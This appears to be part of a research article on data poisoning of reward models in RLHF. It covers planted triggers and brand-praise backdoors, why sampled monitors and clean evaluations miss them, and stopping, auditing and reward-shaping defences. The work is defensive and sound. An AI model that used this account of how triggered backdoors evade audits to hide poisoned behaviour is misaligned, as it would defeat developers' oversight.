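A developer is more likely to miss a takeover if some training prompts contain the trigger and they examine only the others. The policy can then learn the poisoned behaviour while the records they examine show, at most, some spillover to prompts without the trigger. Wang, Wu and colleagues' attack on "How" questions did spill over, but Rando and Tramèr's backdoor didn't show in average clean reward on ordinary prompts.

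Triggered errors can be hard to find even in a complete log. If 0.5 per cent of prompts contain the trigger and each step uses 16 prompts, a triggered prompt comes up about once in 12 steps. A random sample of 48 answers from the whole run, as many as the fixed monitor read, has only a 21 per cent chance of including an answer to one. Averages over all answers would barely change. The probes and the simulator would have the same problem, because someone has to choose the prompts they start with. None of the research teams tested them on a triggered error.

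A developer who doesn't know the trigger can still search the log for suspicious responses. For a backdoor like Rando and Tramèr's, the developer would run a separate safety classifier on every high-reward answer and read the prompts behind the ones it rejects. Harmful answers with high rewards should be rare in a clean run, and an odd word shared by several of their prompts would point to the trigger. This search would miss a backdoor that makes the model mention a brand, because the answers would be harmless and only their link to the trigger would be suspicious.

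## How should early stopping and checkpoint selection work if the reward may be poisoned?

Developers should release the earliest checkpoint that scores about as well as the best one on a clean evaluation, but still assume it has some of the poisoned feature. How much early stopping helps depends on how the feature grows. If it doesn't spread until clean reward flattens, stopping at that point gives up almost no clean reward and leaves the feature as common as it was before training. If it grows steadily, stopping there leaves it rare, but more common than before training. If the policy exploits it within a few updates, every trained checkpoint has it, so the developer has to fix the reward.

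| Rule for choosing a checkpoint | Late takeover | Steady growth | Immediate exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy reward | Picks a checkpoint after the takeover | Picks the last checkpoint, where the feature is most common | Picks a fully exploited policy |
| Proxy reward flattens | Avoids the feature if training stops at the first plateau | Leaves a little or a lot, depending on the threshold | Stops after the feature has spread |
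| Fixed KL budget | Avoids the feature if the budget runs out before the takeover | Leaves an amount that the budget determines | Spends part of the budget on the feature straight away |
| Peak on a clean evaluation | Avoids most of the feature if it lowers quality | Leaves a little if the feature lowers quality, possibly a lot if it doesn't | Picks an exploited policy or the untrained one |
| First alarm from a detector | Stops soon after the takeover begins | Stops once the feature is common enough to notice | Stops with only the untrained policy to go back to |

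Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward is a bad rule in every column, because it counts the bonus as an improvement. In the toy model, the proxy reward is still rising at t = 18, when 89 per cent of responses praise the brand.

### Waiting for the proxy reward to flatten

Many developers lack the resources for frequent clean evaluations, so they watch the training reward and stop when it levels off. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, propose stopping when the reward gained over the last k steps is at most a fraction δ of the total gain since the start. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. The reward rose slowly for the first tenth of the run, jumped during the second tenth and then flattened, with 70 to 80 per cent of the gain coming before the plateau.

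The paper's abstract instead advises that training beyond 70 to 80 per cent of one epoch brings negligible gains. The difference could matter a lot with a poisoned reward. If the toy model's plateau, at t = 6, falls a fifth of the way through a run, stopping there leaves praise in 2 per cent of responses, while stopping at 70 per cent of the run leaves it in 97 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues tracked only the training reward, so their curves can't show what clean reward did on the plateau.

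In the toy model, a stricter threshold also produces a worse checkpoint, because the proxy reward rises in two waves with only a short pause between them. With a window of three time units and δ at 5 per cent, the rule stops training at about t = 8.3, when 6 per cent of responses contain praise. With δ at 4 per cent, the pause never satisfies the rule, so training continues to about t = 20.5, when 97 per cent of responses contain praise.

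### Setting a KL budget

A KL penalty or a cap on KL divergence limits the feature even if no one has detected it. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty affects clean reward much like early stopping does, because clean reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. In the toy model, a penalty of β = 1/6 leaves praise at 2 per cent however long training lasts, so the developer doesn't have to time the stop.

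The developer has to choose the budget, and the right one depends on how much the policy has left to learn. With a budget of 1.58 nats, which the toy policy reaches at t = 6, a policy that starts with 20 per cent good answers uses nearly all of it to improve quality and ends with praise in 2 per cent of responses. A policy that starts with 80 per cent good answers needs only about 0.22 nats to perfect its quality, and the rest goes to praise, which reaches 28 per cent of responses. A developer who reuses an old budget on a better model could therefore get far more of the poisoned feature.

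Gao and colleagues give two further reasons for caution about KL budgets. They point out that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small budget, and a brand mention is such a change. They also found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n, so a budget that suits one method doesn't transfer to the other.

### Stopping on a clean evaluation

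In the toy model, stopping at the clean plateau (about t = 6) is a good rule, but it leaves praise at 2 per cent, twenty times its starting share. Accepting 95 per cent quality instead of 99 would stop training at t = 4.3, with praise at 0.9 per cent. Under the ordinary gradient, praise would still be close to its starting share.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest clean score is risky. If praise doesn't affect quality, nearly every checkpoint after t = 6 scores between 99 and 100 per cent, and a test on 500 prompts barely distinguishes them. The top scorer could have praise in 2 per cent of its responses or in nearly all of them. Choosing the earliest checkpoint within about a point of the best score avoids leaving that to chance and loses very little quality.

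If the feature does lower quality, the developer can wait for the score to fall and then return to an earlier checkpoint. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *EvalStop* that a training job should stop after two successive falls in its evaluation score and keep the best checkpoint. Suppose praise lowers quality by 0.3 points and the developer evaluates the toy policy every three time units. The scores at t = 3, 6, 9 and 12 are 0.83, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.91. The rule stops the run at t = 12, when 29 per cent of responses contain praise, and returns the checkpoint from t = 6, when 2 per cent do.

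Zhang and colleagues tested their rule in a simulator of a computing cluster. In 60 per cent of the simulated RLHF jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it kept improving. The rule caught 99.3 per cent of the declining jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5 per cent of the improving ones. Stopping every job at a fixed point cut short 64.5 per cent of the improving jobs. Stopping jobs when the training loss plateaued caught only 38.3 per cent of the declining ones.

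Those figures are for synthetic curves with the rise and fall of overoptimization built in, so they are weak evidence about real training. They also depend on accurate evaluations. When the researchers raised the noise in the scores to a standard deviation of 0.12, the rule caught 69.6 per cent of declining jobs and wrongly stopped 14 per cent of healthy ones. Less frequent evaluation also reduced the savings, from 24 per cent of the planned computation with an evaluation at every 5 per cent of the run to less than 1 per cent with one at every 30 per cent.

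The simulator didn't include a run whose clean score goes flat and stays flat, which a harmless-looking brand mention would produce. With independent noise, three successive scores on a flat stretch are in descending order one time in six, and ten scores contain two successive falls about 77 per cent of the time. The rule would therefore usually stop such a run, but only by chance, and the "best" checkpoint it kept would be an arbitrary one from the plateau.

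#### Poison that a clean evaluation can't rank

If poisoned behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, a clean evaluation can't rank checkpoints by that behaviour unless its prompts include the trigger. Even if five of 1,000 prompts did, a complete takeover could lower the average score by at most half a point out of 100, which a developer would probably dismiss as noise. The developer would have to score the triggered prompts separately, which requires knowing or guessing the trigger.

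An evaluator trained on the same corrupted comparisons also fails, because it has probably learned the same bonus. In the toy model, an evaluator with the full half-point bonus scores the checkpoint from t = 6 at 1.00 and the one from t = 18 at 1.45, so it ranks the worse one higher. An evaluator that has learned only part of the bonus can fail too. If praise lowers quality by 0.3 points and the evaluator adds 0.4 for it, more praise still raises its score. Averaging several reward models trained on the same data doesn't help, and neither does using a held-out part of that data.

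Separate data may not be enough if the evaluator shares the bias, as the Arena-Hard judge may have for some features planted in CHERRL.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues give a rule that comes with a proof, at the price of stopping very early. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. For a model that gives one answer per prompt, this is just the probability of each answer. The average reward is then a linear function of these numbers, so a reward has a direction, and there is an angle between the proxy reward and the true one. Let θ be an upper limit on that angle. The rule is to stop at the first step where

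gain in average proxy reward / distance moved < sin(θ) × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward's vector, leaving out any part that no policy can affect.

If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy reward, it gains ‖R‖ × cos(φ) of proxy reward per unit of distance. The true reward's direction may differ from the proxy's by up to θ, so the true reward could fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently once cos(φ) < sin(θ). With θ at 30 degrees, the developer stops when the proxy reward's rate of gain drops below half of its maximum.

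Theorem 1 in the paper guarantees that no step before the stopping point lowers any true reward within θ of the proxy. By Corollary 1, if the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training, this stopping point also has the best worst case of any checkpoint in the run. In the researchers' small decision problems, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

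The toy model shows why the rule can sacrifice a lot of clean reward. If praise doesn't affect quality, the angle between the proxy and clean rewards is 26.6 degrees, and the rule stops training at about t = 7.3, when 99.7 per cent of answers are good and 3.6 per cent contain praise. If praise lowers quality by 0.3 points, the angle is 43.3 degrees and the rule stops training before the first step, although clean reward would have climbed from 0.2 to 0.99. This happens because the rule protects against every reward within 43.3 degrees of the proxy, including one that gives credit almost only to good answers that praise the brand. Early training mostly adds good answers without praise, which would earn little under that reward. A person could dismiss that possibility at once, but the rule can't take such knowledge into account.

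The guarantee also fails if θ is too small. A developer who doesn't suspect poison and estimates the angle from ordinary comparisons would underestimate it. With θ near zero, the rule would hardly ever stop a run. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a costly method such as expert judgement, but the experts would need to see answers with the poisoned feature. The distance is also hard to measure for language models, because the number of possible answers is enormous.

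### Stopping at an alarm

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose stopping early when their reward model, InfoRM, classifies too many of the policy's responses as outliers. Across four language models and three datasets, the share of outliers stayed low early in reinforcement learning and then rose sharply. Steady growth from a low base would also produce this pattern.

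The signal might work well on a poisoned feature that is rare at first. It measures distance relative to how much the starting policy's responses vary in each direction, so a change in a direction where they hardly vary produces a large distance. Suppose InfoRM gives brand praise its own direction and uses 100 dimensions, so that ordinary responses have a squared distance of about 100 and the cut-off is about 136. If 0.1 per cent of the starting policy's responses contain praise, praise adds about 1,000, which puts a response far above the cut-off. If an attacker has raised the starting share to 8 per cent by also poisoning the supervised data, praise adds only about 12, and most responses with praise stay below the cut-off. These figures are calculated and haven't been tested on poisoned data. Miao and colleagues also found that outliers in a standard reward model didn't reliably correspond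 to hacked responses, so a developer would have to train InfoRM itself to use the signal.

Any detector will raise the alarm only after the feature has begun to spread, so the developer should return to a checkpoint from well before the alarm. In the toy model, if the alarm sounds when praise reaches 5 per cent, going back two time units cuts praise to 1.9 per cent.

### What an audit of the chosen checkpoint finds

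An audit of 200 responses would probably reveal the feature at the clean plateau, but auditing only the starting policy would usually miss it. If 2 per cent of responses contain praise at the plateau, an audit of 200 has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 0.1 per cent do before training, the chance is 18 per cent.

An auditor who sees a brand name once may not notice a problem, however. One who knew to look for Coca-Cola could raise an alarm at three mentions in 200 responses, which would catch the 2 per cent policy 76 per cent of the time and almost never flag the 0.1 per cent one. An auditor who doesn't know the feature has to compare many words at once, and 200 responses are too few for that. In 1,000 responses, a word that has gone from 0.1 to 2 per cent appears about 20 times instead of once. Flagging every word that appears in at least eight responses would almost certainly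 catch it, and would also flag, on average, fewer than one of 10,000 words that stayed at 0.1 per cent. Training on clean rewards changes word frequencies too, so a person still has to judge which changes make sense.

The 2 per cent also matters after release because developers often continue training released models. If they keep using the same poisoned reward, praise will reach half of responses in 7.8 more time units, compared with 13.8 from the original start. Under best-of-32, 48 per cent of prompts would have at least one sample that praises the brand, compared with 3 per cent at the original start. If they switch to a clean reward, the toy model predicts that praise will stay at 2 per cent unless it lowers quality.

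### Making the reward saturate

Developers can also change the reward so that the exact stopping point matters less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the reward model's score through a sigmoid:

training reward = σ(score − score of a reference answer)

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is steepest where the policy starts, since the starting policy scores about as well as the reference, and it levels off as the policy improves. With PPO on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the policy trained this way for one epoch won 70.8 per cent of length-corrected comparisons with the starting model on AlpacaEval, while the policy trained on raw scores won 0.1 per cent. The win rate also stayed high for longer, so the plateau in training reward became a usable signal to stop. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL penalty tenfold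 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, which fits Gao and colleagues' comparison with early stopping.

Saturation of the training reward should weaken a planted bonus as the policy improves. A two-point bonus adds 0.38 to the training reward of an answer that otherwise ties with the reference, but only 0.04 to one that is already three points better. But a wide window of checkpoints with high win rates doesn't prove that a planted feature is rare, because a feature such as a brand mention might not affect the win rate.

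A badly placed curve has the opposite effect. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid with its midpoint three points above the reference, so the reward rose slowly at first and then steeply. Win rates were lower early on, and reward hacking appeared late in training. On that curve, a two-point bonus adds 0.05 to the reward for an answer that ties with the reference and 0.91 for one that is two points better. Clean progress would therefore increase the reward for the poisoned feature and cause a late takeover, because of the curve's shape and not because clean gains had run out. These experiments involved ordinary reward-model errors, so applying the result to poisoned rewards is an inference.

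Bounded rewards offer less protection under other training methods. Best-of-n selects the same answers, because a sigmoid with a single reference doesn't change which answer scores highest. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, which can undo the sigmoid's compression when a group's answers are nearly tied. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit under GRPO, but they attribute this to GRPO having no value network for the bounded reward to stabilize.

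### Correcting the policy with audits

Stopping early limits a feature that the reward keeps promoting, whereas the results of an audit can be used to counteract it. Moya and colleagues reversed the outcome in their digit-replacement task this way. They used the hacks found in the audits to estimate which change to the model's parameters would make hacks more likely. They removed the part of that change that would also affect how many answers the checker accepts, then moved the parameters in the opposite direction. Because acceptance keeps rising as before, any probability taken from hacks has to go to correct answers.

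| Share of accepted answers audited | Audits per run | Correct answers at the end | Hacks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| One quarter | 72 | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| All | 293 | 97.2% | 1.7% |

Each run sampled only 320 answers, so 72 audits is a small number but a large fraction of the data. Auditing half of the accepted answers gave 93.9 per cent correct, less than auditing a quarter, which suggests that differences this small are mostly noise. Removing the acceptance part of the correction made little difference to the final result, but correctness after five rounds was 66 per cent instead of 85 per cent.

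The proof behind the method, Theorem 5.1, holds only while the correction outweighs the pressure towards hacks. It also assumes that audits cover all the hacks, although the experiments show that partial coverage can be enough. In this task hacks were common from the start, and a program could check every answer exactly. If a feature appeared in one answer per thousand, 72 audits would miss it 93 per cent of the time, and the method would then have no detected examples to correct.

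The reward is easier to correct once a developer knows which feature is poisoned. In the toy model, auditing a quarter of responses and deducting two points from each audited response that praises the brand cancels the half-point bonus on average. The share of responses that praise the brand then stays constant, and a larger deduction reduces it.

### A procedure

These steps combine the rules, and each depends on an assumption that an attacker might be able to break.

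1. Before reinforcement learning, sample several thousand responses from the starting policy and keep them for comparison. If the attacker has also poisoned the supervised data, the feature will already be common in this sample and won't stand out later.
2. Take the training prompts from a different source than the preference data. This keeps a secret trigger out of training, provided that it is an odd string that ordinary users wouldn't write. It does nothing against untriggered poison.
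3. Build a clean evaluation with people or a judge that had no contact with the preference data, and report scores separately for different kinds of prompt. The evaluators must not share the attacker's preference by coincidence.
4. Train with a reward that saturates, add a modest KL penalty, and save and evaluate checkpoints often. This buys time if the bonus is moderate and the feature starts out rare.
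5. Choose the earliest checkpoint whose clean score is within a point or so of the best. An earlier checkpoint is safer only if the feature grows during training, so this fails if the policy exploits the reward within the first few updates.
6. Compare about 1,000 responses from that checkpoint with the original sample, and look for words and habits that have become many times more common. The auditor has to recognize an unwanted change, and the prompts have to be ones on which the poison pays.
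7. If the audit finds something, remove the suspect comparisons, retrain the reward model and start again from the original policy. Continuing from the chosen checkpoint would keep the head start that the feature has gained. Starting again helps only if the original policy is clean and the developer has found most of the poisoned pairs.
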